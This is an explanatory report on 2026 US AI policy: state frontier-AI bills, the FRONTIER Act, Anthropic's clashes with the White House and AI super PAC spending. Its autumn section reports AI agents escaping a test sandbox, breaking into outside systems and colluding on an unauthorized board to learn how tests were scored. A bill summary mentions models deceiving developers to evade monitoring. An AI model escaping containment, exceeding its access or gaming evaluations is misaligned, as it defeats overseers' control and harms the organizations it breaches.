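Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah House member who once worked in sales at Google, announced a bill on frontier AI in January 2026, the day before the legislature met. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a substitute text that Fiefia proposed on 28 January, covers developers of models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

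These large developers would have had to publish and follow a safety plan explaining how they decided whether a model posed a catastrophic risk, what they did to reduce that risk, and how they protected the model from theft. The bill defined a catastrophe as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The incident had to result from a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The last of these, which a Utah Republican included in his bill, is the risk most associated with "doomers".

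Companies would have had to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. An incident could include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Companies would also have had to send the state a summary every three months of the risks from models they were using internally. A first violation could have cost up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million.

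Fiefia's bill also required a separate child protection plan from any company whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. When he launched the bill, he claimed that 90% of Utah voters supported it, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. The campaigns over SB 1047 are a good reason to be cautious about such figures. Deseret News (2026) reported that some of the state's leading AI policy experts were already worried about a clash with the Trump administration.

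A Utah House committee approved HB 286 with no votes against. Then, on 12 February, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes the letter and reports that the bill died in the Senate, but it may never have left the House. The legislative tracker WritingPartners lists it as "circled" in the House, which means that members had postponed debate on it. Another tracker, BillTrack50, records that the House filed it on 6 March with the bills that had not passed.

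Calling the bill "unfixable" was odd, since Fiefia could have removed any provision the White House disliked. Under the December order, Trump's proposed federal law would leave state protections for children alone, so the officials probably did not object to the child protection plan. They presumably objected to any state regulation of frontier developers, but we can't tell from their letter whether they doubted the danger.

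On 23 June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The result suggests that HB 286, which the White House had condemned, did him little harm among Republican voters, though they were choosing a senator, so the vote wasn't a referendum on the bill.

### Utah and Illinois compared

While Fiefia was campaigning, Illinois passed a stricter bill on the same subject. The Illinois entries in the table come mostly from LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

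| | Utah HB 286 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish, follow and update every year |
| Outside audits | None required | Every year |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Child protection plan | Required for large chatbots | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
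| Lead sponsor | Doug Fiefia, Republican | Mary Edly-Allen, Democrat |
| Votes | House committee: none against | Senate 52 to 5; House 110 to 0 |
| Republican votes in favour | All who voted in the committee | At least 12 in the Senate and 32 in the House |
| Outcome | Failed | Passed both chambers in May 2026 |

The Republican totals for Illinois are minimums. Democrats held 40 seats in the Senate and 78 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, any yes votes beyond those numbers had to come from Republicans. Five months after Trump threatened to sue states with AI laws he disliked, eleven Republicans co-sponsored the bill, including the party's leaders in both chambers, John Curran and Tony McCombie.

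These votes show that some Republican legislators will support rules aimed at catastrophic AI risk. The comparison also suggests that strictness did not decide which bills passed, because the Illinois bill passed while requiring annual audits and faster reports. A Republican sponsor was not enough to protect a bill from a Republican White House.

Comparing two bills can't show how much party matters relative to content, because too much else differed. Democrats controlled Illinois and had no reason to obey Trump's officials. Illinois Republicans could not have blocked the bill, so they risked little by supporting it, while Utah Republicans could stop theirs and had a president of their own party asking them to. Lobbying may also have differed. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists were urging legislators to copy California and New York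 to create a "de facto" national standard. Trump's position may have been changing too, since by May he was considering an order on what AI developers should report. A better test would compare the same bill, in the same month, in several states run by each party.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte of California did more than any other Republican to bring rules for frontier AI to Congress. He has a master's degree in AI and made a fortune from video games. He also voted against certifying the 2020 election results, and Trump has endorsed him several times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), so he was hard to dismiss as a liberal or a "doomer".

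On 4 June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state laws on AI model development for three years. A commission of House Democrats rejected it within hours, as did labour unions and consumer groups, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July the sponsors put the provisions on catastrophic risk into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

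The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the 10^26 threshold and defines catastrophe almost exactly as HB 286 did. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire auditors every year to check that they followed them. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to let a licensed outside organization judge whether their precautions were good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The secretary of commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that neither Utah's bill nor SB 53 gave anyone.

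In exchange, Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- telling the public or the state about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them;
- outside audits and verification of that work;
- reporting safety incidents.

States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own AI purchases, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. The word "new" is slightly confusing, because the section stops states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office makes the intention clear by naming SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as targets. If Utah had passed HB 286, Section 9 would have blocked the bill's safety plans and incident reports. Its child protection plan would have survived,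 and its whistleblower protections probably would have too.

Obernolte and Fiefia are both Republicans and proposed nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, but they disagree about preemption. On 16 June Fiefia joined 202 other state lawmakers in opposing the three-year freeze in Obernolte's draft. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to challenge state laws it was not supposed to affect.

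People who take the risk seriously have good reasons to support the federal bill. An AI model developed in California can cause harm in Utah, and a federal official can order a developer to stop. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI made a related case for improving the June draft, arguing that the government had already been surprised once and had improvised a response with powers never designed for frontier AI.

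People with the same fears also have good reasons to oppose preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI regulation, called state lawmakers a "backstop" for the past two decades of inaction in Congress, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. If federal rules proved too weak, states could not add to them in the three areas, and Congress might take years to act. The bill makes weak rules harder to fix because it lets regulators raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Developers are learning to train capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model could one day fall below the threshold. States might still be able to regulate that model, because the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, but a court would probably have to decide.

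Views on preemption therefore depend heavily on whom people trust to enforce the rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, Trump's commerce secretary would appoint the main regulator and decide when to suspend a model, so a Democrat who is very worried about AI could still prefer to leave regulation to California. The bill partly addresses this concern by letting state attorneys general sue companies that break the federal rules on transparency and audits, but states could not write stricter rules.

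On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published a revised summary of her proposal, which would now make the federal rules a minimum. States could keep more protective laws, and the federal rules would override only weaker ones. She had not yet released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The change would answer Carson's main objection, but companies would lose most of what they stood to gain, since they would again have to follow different rules in different states.

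## Anthropic, its opponents and the money in the 2026 midterms

The AI companies and investors with the most at stake in preemption also tried to influence who would be elected to vote on it. In the 2026 congressional elections, one network of political committees spent at least $54 million, mostly on candidates it expected to favour light federal rules. A second network spent more than $63 million on candidates who wanted stricter ones, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz funded much of the first network. Anthropic, which the Trump administration had been attacking since the previous autumn, was the best-known donor to the second.

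### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", as 404 Media reported. He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's fears. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

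In 2023, Andreessen had also accused large AI companies of wanting rules that served their own interests, but now a White House official was accusing one company by name.

Sacks had a point that Anthropic's support helped SB 53 in California. But the law exempts small companies from its main duties, so it would be a poor way to hold back start-ups. His claim that Anthropic frightened other states into legislating is weaker still, because Colorado's law on discrimination and Tennessee's on musicians' voices address concerns that did not depend on Anthropic's warnings.

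Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, his chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics" (Amodei, 2025). He listed a $200 million agreement with the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Anthropic's public praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. He acknowledged opposing the ten-year freeze on state AI laws but pointed out that nearly every senator had voted against it too. He said he preferred a single federal standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress was too slow.

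In his statement, Amodei tried to persuade Republicans that Anthropic was on their side. He agreed with JD Vance that the country should maximize AI's benefits and minimize its harms, and with Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley that selling advanced chips to China was a mistake. To answer claims that Anthropic's models were politically biased, he cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He did not use the words "catastrophe" or "extinction," and he evidently thought that arguments about China would persuade Republicans more than warnings about rogue AI.

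Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). His support probably didn't help Amodei convince Republicans that the company was nonpartisan.

In November Sacks extended his attack to groups close to Anthropic. He said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology culture, who argued that a few donors close to effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms,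 and he attributed the difference to "propaganda money". Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential as well as "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view.

Even if Weiss-Blatt is right about the money, Sacks could be wrong about its effect, since opinion in China and the United States could differ for many reasons. If the donors were trying to frighten Americans about rogue AI, they had little success. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned about AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports this finding.

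### The dispute over military use

In February 2026 Anthropic quarrelled with the administration over defence work, which Amodei had earlier cited as proof of common purpose. The company had barred the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, limits that Amodei called "red lines". On 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and said that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

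Trump and Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, blacklisted the company anyway, hours before the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei told CBS that he and his colleagues were "patriotic Americans" and that crossing the red lines would be "contrary to American values".

This dispute was about whether a supplier can limit how the government uses its product, not whether AI might cause a catastrophe. A libertarian who dismisses warnings of catastrophe could side with Anthropic because he dislikes surveillance, and a hawk who fears losing control of AI could side with Hegseth because she doesn't want a company vetoing military decisions. But after the president blacklisted Anthropic, a Republican official who praised its safety research was also praising an opponent of the president.

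The episode is evidence against Sacks's view that Anthropic talks about danger to make money, since the company risked losing a large customer. It doesn't refute him, because a reputation for principle can also attract engineers and customers.

### "Doomer" after the attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he was allegedly trying to break into. He had written online about existential risk from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages on a public chat server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

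The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry figures who blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". Opponents had mostly used the word to mock people as gloomy or accuse them of holding back progress, but Lehane used it to hold them partly responsible for a violent crime.

PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and others in the AI safety community condemned it too. The applause came mostly from people outside that community, who joked about the attack on Reddit and Instagram or asked where they could contribute to the suspect's bail. Within two days police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house, and neither had any reported connection to the first suspect. Many people were angry with AI executives for reasons unrelated to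 extinction risk.

Lehane's complaint still has some merit. If activists tell millions of people that a few companies may kill everyone, one or two listeners may decide that violence is justified. Some safety groups had already worried about this. The Center for AI Safety had parted ways with its director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him, over a podcast remark about burning down AI laboratories. Transformer replied that climate activists have given dire warnings for decades without provoking much violence against oil executives. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because few climate activists think that stopping a handful of companies would save the world.

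Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that the money flowing to the rival camps had polarized the field. She said policymakers now either embraced "AI safety" or pushed back against it, when AI's effects on civil rights needed more of their attention. Ethics researchers had made the same complaint in 2023, but by 2026 far more of that money was going into elections.

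### Two networks, each with an arm for both parties

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, the first large one devoted to AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised support from investors and executives, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later.

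| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| What it wants | One national framework in place of state AI laws | Stronger safeguards on AI developers |

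The two networks' policies overlapped. Both supported some safeguards, especially for children, and they disagreed mainly about preemption, according to a CNBC article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that Leading the Future backed Jay Obernolte in his California primary. Two days after the primary, Obernolte released the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, which combines safety rules with preemption. Public First spent more than $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, one of the six House members who had questioned the quality of AI safety research in 2023.

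Both networks needed allies in both parties to get a bill past the Senate's 60-vote threshold, as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election. Opponents of regulation have an easier task because 41 senators can block a bill, but they too are safer with allies in both parties, since control of Congress may change.

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as building a huge fund, then using it to punish opponents and reward possible allies in either party. Leading the Future gave each of its two arms $5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $10 million in the second, according to two 2026 Axios reports, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

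Separate partisan arms let each network tailor its message to primary voters in each party. This matters in districts where one party always wins, because the primary effectively decides who takes the seat. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that by mid-March Leading the Future had supported only Republicans in Texas. In Illinois, the group spent more than $1 million helping Melissa Bean, a Democrat, defeat rivals to her left, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

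The people funding Leading the Future favored Republicans more than the network did. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that over the election cycle Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million, primarily to Republican campaigns. These totals probably include their gifts to Leading the Future. A Democrat whom Think Big supported was therefore benefiting from donors who also funded her party's opponents.

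Anthropic gave money to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections, Sledge reports. The condition may have made little practical difference, because Anthropic's money could pay for policy advertising and free other donors' money for campaigns. The condition also makes the accounts hard to follow. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the nonprofit received $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That would leave only $40 million for elections, yet Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. It may have raised more later, collected money directly through its super PACs, or counted policy advertising in its total.

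### What voters saw

Leading the Future released its first two candidate advertisements in December 2025. In one, it supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump conservative" and talked about investing in American technology to beat China, but did not mention AI, according to Gold (2025) in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. In the other, it attacked Alex Bores, a New York Democrat, over his record on AI.

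The Texas advertisement was more typical of those that followed. The narrator of an advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted Trump's praise of her. Another AI-funded advertisement praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies. ArcaMax remarked that its text was so generic that AI might have written it. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that researchers critical of the industry had collected more than 175 advertisements for federal and state candidates by August, and that most of them did not discuss AI.

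Voters could hardly have learned from these advertisements which party was supposed to be worried about AI. Politicians could learn more, because super PACs must report their spending and any legislator can look up who paid to help or hurt a colleague. If the money divided anyone into camps over AI, it was more likely to be candidates and legislators than the public.

### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

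Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress, the same week Scott Wiener announced his own campaign in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

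Leading the Future made Bores its first target. He was not close to being the front-runner at the time, and Weigel thought the attention helped him (*Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, 2025). Bores said the network's backers sounded "terrified" of him. WYSU (2026) reported that Think Big argued in an early advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

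Think Big spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). In June, Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

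If Leading the Future wanted to keep supporters of the RAISE Act out of that seat, its spending failed. It may instead have wanted to warn other legislators against writing such a law, but they could reasonably have concluded that the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Public First's $15 million could explain his rise equally well, and nobody can separate the two effects.

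The victory caused Leading the Future trouble with its own donors. After many OpenAI employees objected, the Brockmans backed out of a second gift of $25 million. Greg Brockman said the network had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). In mid-October Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only Democrat among the network's named funders, said he would not give again. He started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats. That month, Altman also said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports.

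Neither network fought many close races after that. Sledge analysed federal records in late October and found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The Bloomberg report gives each network's record, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided. The percentages and averages below are calculated from its figures.

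| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional candidates supported | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |
| Spending on the midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Average per candidate supported | About $3.7 million | About $1.1 million |

Leading the Future looks much more successful than Public First partly because it supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help. Public First spent far more per candidate and took on harder contests, including Bores's primary and Foushee's narrow win over a challenger from the left. To compare the networks fairly, we would need to know how many of each network's winning candidates would have lost without its support.

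The Democratic wave also distorts the comparison. Stan, citing a Fortune tally of the closest races, reports that most Republicans supported by either network lost. So a network's record depended partly on how many vulnerable Republicans it had chosen months earlier. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

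This makes it hard to learn much from even the most embarrassing defeat. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in South Carolina supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Carson told Politico the result proved that "being pro-data center can't help you". He may be right, but Republicans also lost in Texas and Ohio, despite spending by cryptocurrency interests and Elon Musk.

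Winning candidates did not always adopt their supporters' views. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and said AI "could also destroy our kids". Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Public First's winners included clearer allies, such as Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law.

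### How much the networks spent

News reports gave very different totals for AI spending on the election:

- Fortune (2026), in late June, counted more than $50 million, of which nearly $28 million came from groups favouring stricter safety rules and $22 million from their opponents.
- Sledge found $50.7 million from the two networks in the primaries alone, including $21.3 million on the Bores race.
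- Stan reported $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White.
- Bloomberg's two figures add up to at least $117 million.

The first two figures are mostly earlier counts of the same money, so adding them to the others would overstate the total. The gap between $79 million and $117 million probably comes from what each count includes. Super PACs must report what they spend urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate. Public First supplied its own total, which may also cover policy advertising, staff and state campaigns. Adding up transfers also counts some money twice, once when Leading the Future gives it to Think Big and again when Think Big buys an advertisement. The $79 million is probably the better measure of spending on congressional races.

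Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised $140 million, but by the spring it had reported receiving only a little over $75 million, according to Transformer. The larger figure seems to have included promised donations, and the Brockmans later broke their promise to give.

For scale, Musk spent more than $445 million on the election and Fairshake spent $166 million.

### Whether the money sorted the parties

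The two networks mostly kept both parties divided. Maloy could accept help from Public First and still campaign on Trump's praise, while the California Democrat Jimmy Panetta could accept nearly $600,000 in help from Leading the Future and talk about preserving American innovation. Such money makes it less risky for a legislator to disagree with her party, because she knows somebody will help defend her.

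The money did more to tie concern about AI risk to particular communities. White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the conflict "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Once each company's allies had a campaign fund, a candidate who supported safety rules could look like Anthropic's candidate, whatever her reasons. Sacks had been saying since 2025 that such rules served Anthropic, and the company's donations made his argument easier to believe. The donations don't show that the rules were bad, and Anthropic could reasonably answer that its opponents spent first.

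The election may have pushed the parties further apart. Many successful Democrats had campaigned against technology companies, and two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. Conway's departure left Leading the Future without a named Democratic donor. Republicans could still respond by moving towards the Democrats. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Politico that her party's promise to "beat China" in AI had not resonated where it needed to. But several of the Republicans Public First had supported lost their races, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, so fewer of them will be in the new Congress to argue for that shift.

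## Autumn 2026: new evidence meets established positions

While the super PACs were buying advertisements, two AI companies whose leaders had helped fund those PACs disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. By mid-September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all saying AI development should slow down. Politicians in both parties heard this news at about the same time, so their responses are a rough test of whether evidence changes the minds of people who have already taken a position.

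### The incidents and the calls to slow down

OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July attack and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents had joined in (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*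 (2026).

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Dario Amodei argued in an essay that AI companies, including his own, should improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed.

The break-in is good evidence that a developer can lose control of its agents during a test, something most people in Washington had only heard predicted. It is much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, and a senator could accept every detail of METR's investigation and still think that very unlikely.

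David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, told the companies that if they thought AI was moving too fast, they could slow themselves down. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Trump's allies in venture capital saw the warnings as a ploy by the biggest companies to obtain favourable rules. Sacks had said much the same about Anthropic a year earlier. His advice to slow down ignores competition, since a company that does so alone may lose its customers to a rival. But he was right that nobody was stopping the companies from acting without Congress.

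### How eleven policymakers responded

The September entries below come mainly from Basu, The Straits Times, AP and *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026).

| | Earlier position | Response in September 2026 | Stated reason | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, president | Cancelled the reporting of safety tests in January 2025 | 14th: called AI takeover a "HOAX" and said the government already had enough power over the companies | America must win the AI race | Not on the risk; later accepted voluntary controls |
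| JD Vance, vice-president | Doubted in May 2025 that America could pause if China did not | By the 15th: had "expressed caution", according to AP | None reported | Unclear |
| Mike Johnson, Republican Speaker | Led the House when it passed the ten-year freeze on state AI laws | 13th to 15th: called fears of extinction overstated, opposed emergency legislation and proposed a meeting with company heads | Companies can regulate themselves, and a moratorium would help China | No |
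| John Thune, Republican Senate leader | Worked on an AI accountability bill with Klobuchar in the previous Congress | 14th: said Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" | This need not harm America's position in the race | More urgent; same partner |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | Already had a bill for federal evaluation of frontier models | By the 15th: had opened an investigation into OpenAI and asked for a vote on his bill | Frontier models must not "blow up the internet and/or the world" | More urgent; same bill |
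| Anna Paulina Luna, Republican representative | Unclear | By the 14th: called for a special session on AI | None reported | Unclear |
| Mike Rogers, Republican Senate candidate | Unclear, but an ally of Trump | By the 14th: said "we must slow down development" | Amodei's warning convinced him, and government needed time to catch up | Yes, by his own account |
| Hakeem Jeffries, Democratic House leader | A commission of House Democrats had rejected a draft federal bill in June | By the 14th: said lawmakers must "act urgently" and called a meeting of his members | The warnings were urgent | More urgent; no single remedy |
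| Chuck Schumer, Democratic Senate leader | Led a working group that recommended at least $32 billion for AI in 2024 | 14th: demanded a classified briefing for all senators | "Warning bells are ringing louder than they ever have" | More urgent; no bill yet |
| Amy Klobuchar, Democratic senator | Worked with Thune; also campaigned against deepfakes | 11th: wanted developers to test models with government experts | To make sure AI is safe | More focused on the gravest risks |
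| Bernie Sanders, independent senator | Called for a ban on superintelligence in early September, before Coxon resigned | 16th: hosted a briefing for senators with outside experts | Congress was failing to protect people | No |

Rogers is the only person in the table who said the warnings had changed his mind. He said so less than two months before the election, while running in Michigan, a swing state, so he had a reason to say it whether or not it was true. He lost to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who wanted to ban superintelligence.

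Most of the others argued more urgently for positions they already held. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether AI agents could damage computer networks (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But the two senators had written their bill long before the break-in, so they were presumably referring to other people's doubts. This fits Fiorina's finding that members of Congress rarely change their positions.

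Trump's post of 14 September gave Republicans an unusually clear cue from their party's leader. He compared the idea of AI destroying humanity to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and called them all hoaxes. A Republican who took the danger seriously was now contradicting the president about something he had blamed on his enemies. If Republican legislators mostly followed such cues, they should have stopped talking about the danger or called it a hoax too.

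Few Republicans repeated the "hoax" description. The next day Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, criticized it, Thune said he was still working with Klobuchar, and Hawley was asking for a vote. Steve Bannon, who appeared at the same Washington conference as Sanders, called AI "a hinge in history". More Republicans said nothing, though. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day, which is surprising during the biggest AI scare Washington had seen. Some may have been avoiding an argument with the president, or they may have had other business.

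Republican senators who did not dismiss the risk still disagreed about how to respond. Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules itself, in "a kind of Manhattan Project". On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass by unanimous consent a bill requiring companies to install a "kill switch" in any advanced model they sold. Any single senator can block such a request, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, did so, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul thought the requirement was so open-ended that it might cover search engines and software for prescribing drugs. He instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, which Kennedy called another delay.

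Democrats agreed more about the danger but proposed remedies that were at least as varied. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to pause advanced AI development and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to submit its models to federal safety reviews. Ruben Gallego wanted a Senate committee with the power to summon witnesses.

### The Senate talks

Thune, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, made the most serious attempt at a law. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. LaCasse (2026) attributes the effort largely to Coxon's resignation two days earlier. Thune and Klobuchar had been working together on AI since the previous Congress, so the resignation probably sped up the talks more than it started them.

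The bill the senators were considering would have given developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could have challenged that decision in federal court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a company was taking precautions, or sent government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

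Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which contained a duty of care and a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Two years later Cruz, who had called federal AI safety standards "woke", was negotiating over similar powers for the federal government. The federal bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, which was something California could not offer him.

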